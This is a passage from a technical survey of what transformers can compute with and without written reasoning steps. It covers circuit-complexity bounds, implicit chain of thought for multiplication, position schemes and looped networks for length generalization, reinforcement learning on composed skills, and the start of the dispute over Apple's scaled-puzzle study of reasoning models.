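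Peng and colleagues overstate how well this theorem explains the failures that Dziri and colleagues found. They think it explains much of them, because multiplication and the list problem both amount to evaluating a circuit. But the theorem concerns arbitrary circuits described in the prompt, whereas long multiplication uses one known circuit for each problem size, and multiplication is in TC⁰.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, managed to prove a bound for several layers without any conjecture. In their task, the prompt contains tables for L functions, listed in the reverse of the order in which the model must use them. Since a position can only read earlier text, the part of the network processing a table can't know which entry the model will need. Chen and colleagues show that L layers can't solve the task when:

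Hdp ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

Here n is the length of the prompt. A small network can do the task easily with one more layer, or with just a single layer if it writes down L intermediate values. This result was the first proof that a chain of thought makes a task easier for multi-layer transformers without assuming an unproved conjecture. But the exponent is so small that, for a two-layer network with the same heads and precision as in the example above, the bound takes effect only when the prompt is longer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens.

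### How much written steps add

The benefit of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give these results for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory |
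| About n | Any finite-state device, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows come from simulating a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, including how it moved along the tape. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then looks back for the last symbol written there. The construction uses an idealized form of attention and slightly modified layers. The table shows what becomes possible, but the claim that about n steps add computational power still depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ can't simulate every finite-state device. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help.

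Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant precision can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's value. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers modulo a fixed value, which is easy to do in parallel, needed only one layer. On three tasks that seem to need sequential work, such as composing permutations, transformers without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed entirely, while those with one needed only a few layers. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain of thought lets them simulate any Turing machine.

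The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on parity with the steps replaced by a repeated dot. This helped far less than writing the parity of each successive part of the string, even when the row of dots was much longer than the input. A dot contains no intermediate result, so it can't carry what the last layer computed back to the first. The extra positions allow more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence.

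Amiri and colleagues also worked out how many steps some problems need, assuming hard attention, in which each head attends to only one position. Computing the middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers then takes at least on the order of N written steps. Long multiplication uses about N² steps, but a method based on the Fourier transform needs only about N log N. Small transformers trained with the shorter method multiplied binary numbers of up to 16 digits, while those trained without steps did not generalize. It is not yet known whether more realistic attention would allow far fewer steps.

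### Expressible but hard to learn

A proof that a transformer can express a solution shows that suitable weights exist. Training still has to find them through many small changes that each slightly improve the model's predictions.

Amiri and colleagues relate the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. Parity is sensitive to every bit. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can represent highly sensitive functions on long inputs only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely produces. Addition has low sensitivity, but multiplication has high sensitivity, especially in the middle digits of the product. When Amiri and colleagues trained a transformer on 12-digit multiplication, it predicted the digits at both ends exactly but was much less accurate in the middle.

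This is one reason for the pattern of correct outer digits described earlier. The middle digits are harder to learn, even for a network with enough layers to compute them.

### Removing the written steps gradually

If the main obstacle is learning, written steps might help during training even if the model doesn't write any when it answers. This idea is called implicit chain of thought. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an early version, trained a teacher model to write out the steps, then trained another model to predict the teacher's internal activations from the question alone.

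Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. For 12 × 34, the steps are the partial products 48 and 360. The model writes all numbers backward, so it first learns to produce 8 4 + 0 6 3 and then the answer, 8 0 4. The researchers then delete the step tokens from the left, starting with the 8, and training continues as they do so, until the model has to give the answer immediately after the question.

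The researchers removed eight tokens in each pass through the training data. Removing sixteen worked less well, as did deleting from the right. They also reset part of the training algorithm after each deletion and occasionally removed extra tokens early, so that the model was better prepared for the next stage.

GPT-2 Small gave these results:

| Digits in each factor | Writes all steps | Ordinary training, no steps | Steps gradually removed |
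|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The earlier method had reached 97% on four-digit factors but only 10% on five-digit ones.

Memorization can't explain the score on nine-digit factors. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such problems, and the training set had only 808,000, or one in a trillion. A 12-layer network can evidently learn a general way to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any partial products. It still makes a separate pass for each digit of the answer, starting with the ones digit, so it doesn't have to do all the work in one pass.

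These scores are for factors of the same length as those in training, so they don't measure length generalization. GPT-2 Small still needed some of the steps to multiply eleven-digit factors, but with the others removed it got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as with the full steps. On the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 51% after the steps were removed, compared with 38% after ordinary training without steps and 68% when it wrote the steps out.

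Ordinary training can also succeed on four-digit factors. Deng and colleagues cite a score of 95% for MathGLM-2B, a two-billion-parameter arithmetic model that writes no steps. The claim that transformers can't learn multiplication is therefore too strong, but gradually removing the written steps during training achieved more with a much smaller network.

### Inside a network that learned to multiply

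To study what ordinary training misses, Bai and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch on the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, one with gradual removal and the other only on questions and answers. Both had two layers with four attention heads each. The first model got every test problem right, while the second got about 1% right. Training the second for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference.

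To see where the second network failed, consider one of their examples, 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965. The table follows the column method described earlier and counts the digit products in each column:

| Digit of the answer, from the right | Digit products added | Total with carry | Digit written | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 5 | 5 | Learned early |
| 2nd | 2 | 16 | 6 | Learned early |
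| 3rd | 3 | 19 | 9 | Learned later |
| 4th | 4 | 49 | 9 | Not learned |
| 5th | 3 | 27 | 7 | Not learned |
| 6th | 2 | 17 | 7 | Not learned |
| 7th | 1 | 41 | 1 | Not learned |
| 8th | 0 | 4 | 4 | Learned early |

The fourth digit of the answer depends directly on all eight digits of the question, and the carry brings in the products from the columns to its right. Bai and colleagues call such connections long-range dependencies. The seventh digit adds only one new product, but the carry it receives depends on all the columns to its right.

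The network did better than guessing on the digits it had not learned. It got about 81% of individual digits right, whereas getting four digits right and guessing the other four at random would average 55%. It had probably picked up part of the pattern in the middle digits without learning to calculate them.

Two tests showed that the networks differed internally. In one, the researchers changed a single digit of the question and measured how this affected the network's prediction for each digit of the answer. In the ordinary network, some digits of the question had too little influence on the middle digits of the answer. In the other, the researchers used a probe to read the column totals, such as 49 and 27 above, from each network's activations. The probe was much more accurate for the successful network.

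The successful network stores products of digit pairs in its first layer, and its second layer retrieves a different set of them for each digit of the answer. The third digit, for example, depends on the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. While processing b₀, the first layer attends to a₂ and b₀. While processing b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁, and another to a₀ and b₂. When the network writes the third digit, its second layer reads from those two positions.

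The network also represents digits in an orderly way. In a three-dimensional view of its final activations, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, with each digit directly opposite the one that differs from it by five. The ordinary network's activations show no obvious pattern.

Bai and colleagues then tried to fix ordinary training by adding a second goal, predicting each column total from two heads in the second layer. With the same two layers and no written steps, the network got 99% of problems right. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, and the sixth digit last.

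The experiment is good evidence that the architecture was not the obstacle at this size, because the extra goal changed what the training rewarded without changing the network's layers. But the column totals are intermediate results from a known algorithm, so the network had help that ordinary question-and-answer data doesn't provide. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication. They suggest that more general fixes exist but don't offer one.

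*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the dependencies in multiplication are long-range only because people write numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighboring values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The layout does matter, but the grid already pairs every digit of one factor with every digit of the other, which is much of what Bai and colleagues' network had to learn.

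### How many steps are best

None of this work gives a reason to stop adding steps, apart from the extra computation and the risk of accumulating errors. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, propose that there is an ideal number of steps and that accuracy falls with fewer or more.

They treat answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. For a model trained on D examples, they argue that the chance of a wrong choice among m options grows in proportion to:

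m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

Here d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. More options make errors more likely because the examples of different answers lie closer together and each answer has fewer examples.

A chain of thought replaces one choice among N options with several choices among fewer options. If each step has m options, a chain of n steps can reach mⁿ answers. Nadgir and colleagues call m the degree of the tree of choices. The total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, and for a fixed N this sum is smallest when every step has the same degree. The best degree and the best number of steps are then:

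m* = e^(d/2) and n* = (2/d) ln N

Suppose there are 4,096 possible answers and d is 4. Each step's error is then proportional to √m, and the totals are:

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

The best degree here is e², or about 7.4 options per step, so four steps with eight options each come closest. Fewer steps make each choice too hard, while more steps add chances to go wrong and hardly make the choices easier.

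The same reasoning applies when a model takes more steps to reach the same answer. Spreading the work over more steps should help, up to a point, if the task's natural steps have a degree above m*, but adding any steps should hurt if the degree is already below m*. In the example, doubling two steps to four reduces the error from 16 to 11.3, but doubling six to twelve raises it from 12 to 17.

To test this, Nadgir and colleagues trained transformers on artificial trees. A list of numbers in the question determines whether the root is 0 or 1, and each branch either copies that value or reverses it. The model has to give the value at a particular leaf, writing the value of each node along the way. Error was lowest when the tree had the same degree at every level. They then lengthened the paths in three-level trees, adding several routes to each answer. Longer paths made a two-layer transformer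 less accurate when the degree was small and more accurate when it was large, as predicted. The more they lengthened the paths, the larger the degree had to be before the extra steps helped.

The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. The researchers used different prompts to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 reason at different lengths on sets of mathematics problems. Error was generally lowest at intermediate lengths. But for DeepSeek-V3, the hardest group of competition problems had no clear optimum, even though the researchers grouped the problems in the way that gave the clearest signal. They say these results don't prove that an ideal length exists.

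The theory also compares upper limits on error, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Its formula for a single choice fits one image-recognition test well, but the fit implies that d is about 6.5, while an earlier estimate for the same images was between 10 and 20.

A more serious problem for multiplication is that n* depends only on d and the number of possible answers, not on the computation needed to choose between them. Parity has only two answers, so for any d of 2 or more, n* is less than one and the model should answer immediately. Yet transformers struggle with parity on long inputs unless they write out steps.

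The theory probably fails on parity because it assumes that inputs with the same answer lie close together, and changing any single bit changes the parity. Nadgir and colleagues saw the effect of breaking this assumption in their image test, where the formula held for groups of related images but not for random groups. The middle digits of a product are also highly sensitive to small changes in the numbers being multiplied, so n* is probably a poor guide to how many steps long multiplication needs.

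## Training on small problems so that larger ones come out right

Writing out steps gives a transformer enough computation for long problems, but the model still has to carry out those steps correctly at lengths it never trained on. GPT-3 learned to reproduce Dziri and colleagues' scratchpads almost perfectly on multiplications of the sizes it trained on, but failed on larger ones. Other researchers have had more success with small transformers by changing the text format, the way the network represents positions, the network's architecture or the order of training.

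All of this work tests length generalization, the most direct check of whether a model has learned a procedure. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) call length generalization perfect if a model trained on limited lengths succeeds at any length, and say such a model has truly learned the algorithm. Experiments can only cover some lengths, though, so a model that adds 100-digit numbers might still fail at 200 digits. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may know how to add a column of digits but be unable to tell which digits of a longer number belong in the same column.

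Fan and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary transformers generalize to longer inputs when counting, sorting or finding the most common symbol, but not when adding, checking parity or copying strings with repeated symbols.

### Reversed digits and running totals

The leading digit of an answer depends on carries from the other digits, so several groups in 2023 and 2024 had models read and write numbers backward, starting with the ones digit.

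The model then needs only two columns for each digit it writes, so the work per digit stays the same however long the numbers are. It adds the digits in the current column and uses the previous column to work out whether there is a carry. If the previous two digits add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. If they add up to 9, the model checks the digit it has already written for that column. A 0 means that a carry came into that column and moves on to the current one, while a 9 means that there was no carry.

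Reversing the digits isn't enough by itself. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* that standard transformers still struggled with long addition after training on millions of examples with reversed digits.

For multiplication, the scratchpad can also keep each step similar to the steps in training. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, use a format with a running total. For 59,843 × 841, with the digits put back in their usual order, it goes as follows:

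| Row | Partial product | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 59,843 × 1 | 59,843 | 59,843 |
| 59,843 × 40 | 2,393,720 | 2,453,563 |
| 59,843 × 800 | 47,874,400 | 50,327,963 |

Each addition combines just two numbers, however many rows there are, whereas Dziri and colleagues' scratchpad added all the rows at once.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes this idea further. The model works in segments and passes a summary from each one to the next, so each segment stays about as long as in training even when the whole solution is orders of magnitude longer. This worked on Sudoku, though the paper acknowledges that this is much easier than true length generalization. The method also requires a summary short enough to fit in a segment but complete enough for every later step, so it should help more with deep problems than with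 wide ones.

### Marking digits by place value

A transformer needs some way to tell where each token is. The simplest is to number the tokens from the start of the text and learn a separate set of values for each number. Take 576 + 361 = 937, written backward:

| Text | 6 | 7 | 5 | + | 1 | 6 | 3 | = | 7 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
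| Place-value position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A model trained on three-digit sums could learn that the digit at position 11 comes from positions 3 and 7. Here these hold 5 and 3, which make 9 with the carry. In a four-digit sum such as 2,576 + 4,361 = 6,937, written backward as 6752 + 1634 = 7396, position 11 holds the first digit of the answer, which should be 6 + 1 = 7. The old rule would instead add the 5 at position 3, from the hundreds column, to the 6 at position 7, from the tens column. The rest of the answer falls at positions 12 to 14, which never appeared in training.

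Training on several lengths teaches the model more of these rules, but the next length up always brings new positions. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) explains that a model with plain positions has to learn addition separately at every position. Its models trained on numbers of up to five digits and failed on longer ones. With relative positions, which encode how far apart two tokens are, the largest model reached 17 digits with at least 75% accuracy. Relative positions only partly solve the problem in the layout above, because the matching digits are 8 and 4 tokens back in the three-digit sum but 10 and 5 back in the four-digit one.

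Another early method put a letter before each digit to mark its column, as in a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. This doubles the length of the answer, and the results were unreliable. McLeish and colleagues report that some earlier models trained this way were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others scored 0% at 90, depending only on their random starting weights and the order of the training data.

McLeish and colleagues put the same information into the position numbers, as in the bottom row of the table. The model can then add the two digits whose position number matches that of the digit it is about to write, and this rule holds at every length. To prepare the model for high position numbers, they started the count during training at a random point between 1 and 100. A three-digit number might have positions 58, 59 and 60. Since the training numbers had up to 20 digits, training covered positions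 up to 119.

Their models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached as much as 99% accuracy on 100-digit addition. They could also add some 120-digit numbers, six times the training length, compared with a previous record of two and a half times. *Position Coupling* (2024), which also gives matching digits the same number, trained models on 30-digit addition and tested them on 200 digits with near-perfect accuracy. The method also worked for multiplying a long number by a two-digit one.

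A follow-up paper, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), combined shared position numbers with a scratchpad. Its models could add longer numbers, and more of them, than they had seen in training, and a refined version could multiply when both factors were longer than in training. Models with the same scratchpad but more general position encodings failed completely at adding thirteen 13-digit numbers.

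These methods show the model which digits have the same place value. McLeish and colleagues suspected that lining up the digits was harder for transformers than the addition itself, and their results support this. But the researchers had to know the algorithm to choose the position numbers, and place value doesn't help with logic puzzles.

### Repeating layers for harder problems

A looped transformer instead changes the network so that it applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Each pass takes in the previous pass's output and a copy of the question. Longer problems can get more passes, so the amount of sequential computation before an answer is no longer fixed.

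To compute parity, for example, the block can shift the string of bits by one place on each pass and update a running answer with the bit that arrives, so a string of n bits takes n passes. Fan and colleagues trained their models only on final answers, but specified the number of passes for each length. Training the block to reach the answer in 10 passes for a 10-bit string and 11 passes for an 11-bit string encourages it to learn a step that it can repeat.

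After training on inputs of fewer than 20 bits, the looped model was nearly perfect at parity on inputs of more than 40. It was also nearly perfect at copying, and at binary addition with the digits in their usual order, on inputs 10 symbols longer than any in training. Ordinary transformers with 20 times as many layers as the repeated block failed on those inputs.

Fan and colleagues also supplied the correct number of passes in their main tests. As an alternative, they let the model run longer and took its most confident answer. This worked well for tasks such as addition, where the answer stopped changing once the model found it, but less well on single problems in the other tasks. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains the model to learn when to stop. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that designs like Fan and colleagues'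 tie the number of passes to input length in both training and testing, so someone who knows the task has already decided how much computation each problem needs.

Looping can also improve models that already have good position numbers. In McLeish and colleagues' experiments, looping combined with repeated copies of the question raised accuracy on addition problems beyond the training range from 92.9% to 99.1%.

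The gains can be short-lived on tasks that seem to need sequential work. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) tested models on keeping track of the contents of several slots through a series of swaps. It compared one repeated layer with an ordinary seven-layer transformer that used about the same computation in training:

| Swaps, all beyond training | Looped model, all slots right | Seven-layer model, all slots right |
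|---|---|---|
| 11–19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| 20–40 | 4.6% | 0% |

At 40 to 80 swaps, the looped model no longer had an advantage. It had extended the range considerably, but it had not learned a step it could repeat indefinitely without error.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, under idealized conditions, training on shallow graphs can carry over to much deeper ones. The result depends on how far the number of passes in training exceeds the difficulty of the training problems. If that gap approaches Δ, a block trained on paths of length s can, for large enough s, handle paths of length about s^q, for any q below 1 + 3^Δ. If Δ is 1, q can approach 4. Training problems that are too hard for the available passes weaken the guarantee, even if they are rare. This suggests that adding a few very large problems to the training set could do harm if the model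 can't yet solve them.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a curriculum, a schedule of increasingly hard problems. A model trained on n-digit problems often gets some (n + 1)-digit problems right, and the method relies on this. In each round, the model answers problems slightly harder than those it trained on, and these answers become training data for the next round.

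The experiment started with a six-layer transformer of 14 million parameters, trained on two million correct examples of reversed addition with numbers of up to 16 digits. Each round added 50,000 problems with numbers one digit longer, using the model's own answers as labels. Accuracy remained near-perfect up to 100 digits. With the same method, a model went from copying 10 symbols to copying more than 120 in about 100 rounds.

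This worked for addition and copying without any check on the model's answers. In multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze, wrong answers entered the training data, produced more wrong answers in the next round, and eventually ruined the model. Lee and colleagues prevented this by filtering answers by length and by majority vote, neither of which requires knowing the correct answer. Starting from pretrained Llama models also sped up progress on several tasks.

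The model has to generalize by only one digit in each round, so when it reaches 100-digit addition, it has just trained on 99-digit problems. But all the information about numbers longer than 16 digits came from the model's own answers, so it must have learned something about addition that extends beyond its original examples.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows in theory that making training examples longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more short ones. That may be one reason why training GPT-3 on well over a million small multiplications did so little to improve its answers on larger ones.

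Training for longer on the same lengths can even make models worse at longer ones. Dziri and colleagues found that prolonged training did not improve GPT-3's performance on larger problems. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that, with the usual training settings, performance on longer texts peaked at 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Turning off weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, moved the peak to 44,000 steps and raised the best score on a test of long texts by 55%. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, also helped substantially. The long-text test measures how well models use long texts, so the same settings may not help with multiplication.

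### Sharpening old skills or learning new ones

Together, these results show that transformers can generalize to deeper problems. Even an ordinary transformer writing one token at a time can do it, which contradicts Dziri and colleagues' broad conclusion about generating text that way. But most of the successes come from small models built for a single task, with a format, position scheme or number of passes chosen by someone who already knew the algorithm. They don't show whether a general language model can learn to extend a procedure without such help.

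Reinforcement learning is a better test of this because it usually gives the model much less guidance. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the steps. But if every attempt fails, training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its ability.

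Reinforcement learning may only make a model more likely to use methods it already has. Researchers test this by comparing models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. If reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 60%, the model would be far more useful, but it could already solve the problem without that training.

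*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that this accounts for the gains. Every line of reasoning it found in models after reinforcement learning was already present in the original models. On some problems, the original models could find a correct solution that the trained models no longer produced.

Later experiments found exceptions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues, including Dziri, adapted the computer game Manufactoria, in which players build factories that sort robots by colored tape. They invented a new programming language for its puzzles so that models could not have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved nothing in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward.

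The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. That produced almost no complete solutions, but it improved the model enough that they could switch to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Dziri and colleagues had looked for this kind of jump in GPT-3 and not found it. On a harder family of puzzles, the same method never produced a complete solution. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that were practically out of its reach, but in this case it needed a more detailed reward than a check of the final answer.

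### From two steps to three or four

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can combine more steps than it trained on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from the two easiest levels of a task and evaluated it on harder levels. On logic grid puzzles, where the model began at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 at the next level. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 beyond them.

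Accuracy at finding greatest common divisors improved much less. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. Even training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%. However, these levels depend on the size of the answer, so they don't measure depth. Euclid's method takes as many steps for 12 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6, as for 1,200 and 1,800, whose greatest common divisor is 600.

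The researchers also trained the model separately on each skill in a pair, then tested it on problems that required both. It improved greatly on the separate skills but usually gained little or nothing on the combination. For instance, learning to find greatest common divisors and polynomial roots didn't help it with problems that combined them.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change strings of text, with meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighboring letters, and another puts brackets around each letter. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on some of the functions, keeping the others for testing.

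Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% for two functions in a row and near zero for three or more. Training on pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% for three in a row and from 1% to 15% for four, even though the test functions had never appeared together in training. It also raised accuracy on three-number problems in an arithmetic game from about 17% to 35%, provided the model already knew the game's basic skills.

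More attempts widened the gap between this model and the original on hard problems. On problems with five functions in a row, the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more likely, the gap should have narrowed. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model pretrained only on single steps in an artificial grammar. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts.

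Still, Yuan and colleagues' model was far from having a general procedure. Its 64% accuracy on two functions corresponds to 80% per function. At that rate, it would have got three functions right 51% of the time and four 41% of the time, but its actual scores were well below that. Some functions lengthen the string, which may make later steps harder.

Training on pairs also helps with larger models and more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplies a number for the next. The table compares its results with those of the other two studies. The fourth column shows accuracy after reinforcement learning on single problems for *Composition-RL*, and accuracy before reinforcement learning in the other rows.

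| Study and task | Training | Test | Comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OMEGA*, common divisors | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | 6% | 10% |
| *OMEGA*, common divisors | Levels 1–4 | Level 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Yuan and colleagues, string functions | Two in a row | Three in a row | 5% | 30% |
| Yuan and colleagues, string functions | Two in a row | Four in a row | 1% | 15% |
| *Composition-RL*, 4-billion-parameter model | Single problems and pairs | Three in a row | 40% | 69% |
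| *Composition-RL*, 30-billion-parameter model | Single problems and pairs | Three in a row | 58% | 78% |

Reinforcement learning may need some examples of combined steps to start from. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. The models improved substantially if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only single problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' results. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already solve occasionally, whereas a model that started with longer chains may have solved too few to learn from.

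Combining skills may also be easier in code. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, teaching features such as gravity and moving boxes separately. For some new combinations of these features, the model then solved 60% to 70% of problems, compared with almost none before training. The researchers' explanation is that a model can merge two pieces of code without finding a new line of reasoning. The model did worse on harder simulations. Its accuracy was 70% to 85% at the difficulty level it was trained on, but only in single digits three levels higher.

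### Chains and branches

The shape of a computation graph affects what models learn, as does its depth. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions of new shapes. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones. Even at the same depth, they had more trouble when most of the work was on the right, as in 20 − (6 ÷ (1 + 2)). A model writing from left to right has to commit to the 20 before writing the part that determines whether the expression reaches the target.

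*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares chains with graphs that branch and merge. In one task, a model starts with the list [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes the item at position 0 and inserts 5 at position 1. Positions count from 0, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30.

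Training on single operations made the model better at those operations but helped little with sequences of them. Training on sequences improved both, and much of the improvement carried over to sequences longer than those in training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions instead gave good results at the trained lengths, but performance dropped sharply on longer problems. The training method, as well as the network, may therefore have contributed to GPT-3's failure after scratchpad training.

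Branching problems were the hardest for every model. The model trained on single operations got almost all of those operations right, but its accuracy on whole branching problems quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The model trained on complete problems did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

He and colleagues explain this mathematically. If ε is the error rate on single operations, the chance of failing a problem with T operations is at most Cε, where C is at least T and depends on how well the single-operation training covers the situations that arise in the full problem. With 30 operations and a 1% error rate, the bound is therefore at least 30%, and it is higher if some of those situations were rare in training. In a branching problem, several operations can be ready at once, and later ones have to retrieve results from different branches.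 Training on single operations never includes a choice between several ready operations, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the whole problem.

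## The dispute over reasoning models and scaled-up puzzles

Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that these models still fail when a problem is large enough. They tested the models on four puzzles and concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. Critics soon replied that the tests were at fault, and the Apple team answered them in a revised version that November.

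### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Apple team used puzzles because they suspected that models had trained on the questions in standard mathematics tests. People scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models scored lower, perhaps because their training data included the older questions. Experimenters can also change a puzzle's size without changing its rules.

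The study used the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, both described earlier, and two other puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which can't cross empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

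| Puzzle | What sets the size n | Moves needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 disks: 255 |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers on each side | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 on each side: 24 |
| River Crossing | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs, two seats: 11 |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n | 4 blocks: 7 |

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. They analyzed 25 attempts for each model and puzzle size, and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. No model could run code. A simulator played out each list of moves. One illegal move failed the whole attempt, but the solution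 didn't have to be the shortest.

### Collapse, shorter thinking and early mistakes

The results depended on puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning models were more accurate. On the largest, both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The researchers also checked every full solution Claude wrote while thinking. With up to four disks, it often found the right answer early, then considered wrong ones. In one printed example, it solved a two-disk puzzle in three moves, then repeated the same solution six times. With five to seven disks, its solutions became slightly more accurate as it kept thinking. With eight or more disks, almost none were right at any point.

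Reasoning models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. The models then began to write fewer, even though most were well below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this drop as a fundamental limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale.

The position of the first mistake is more informative. In River Crossing with three pairs, Claude typically made its first mistake around the fourth of eleven moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

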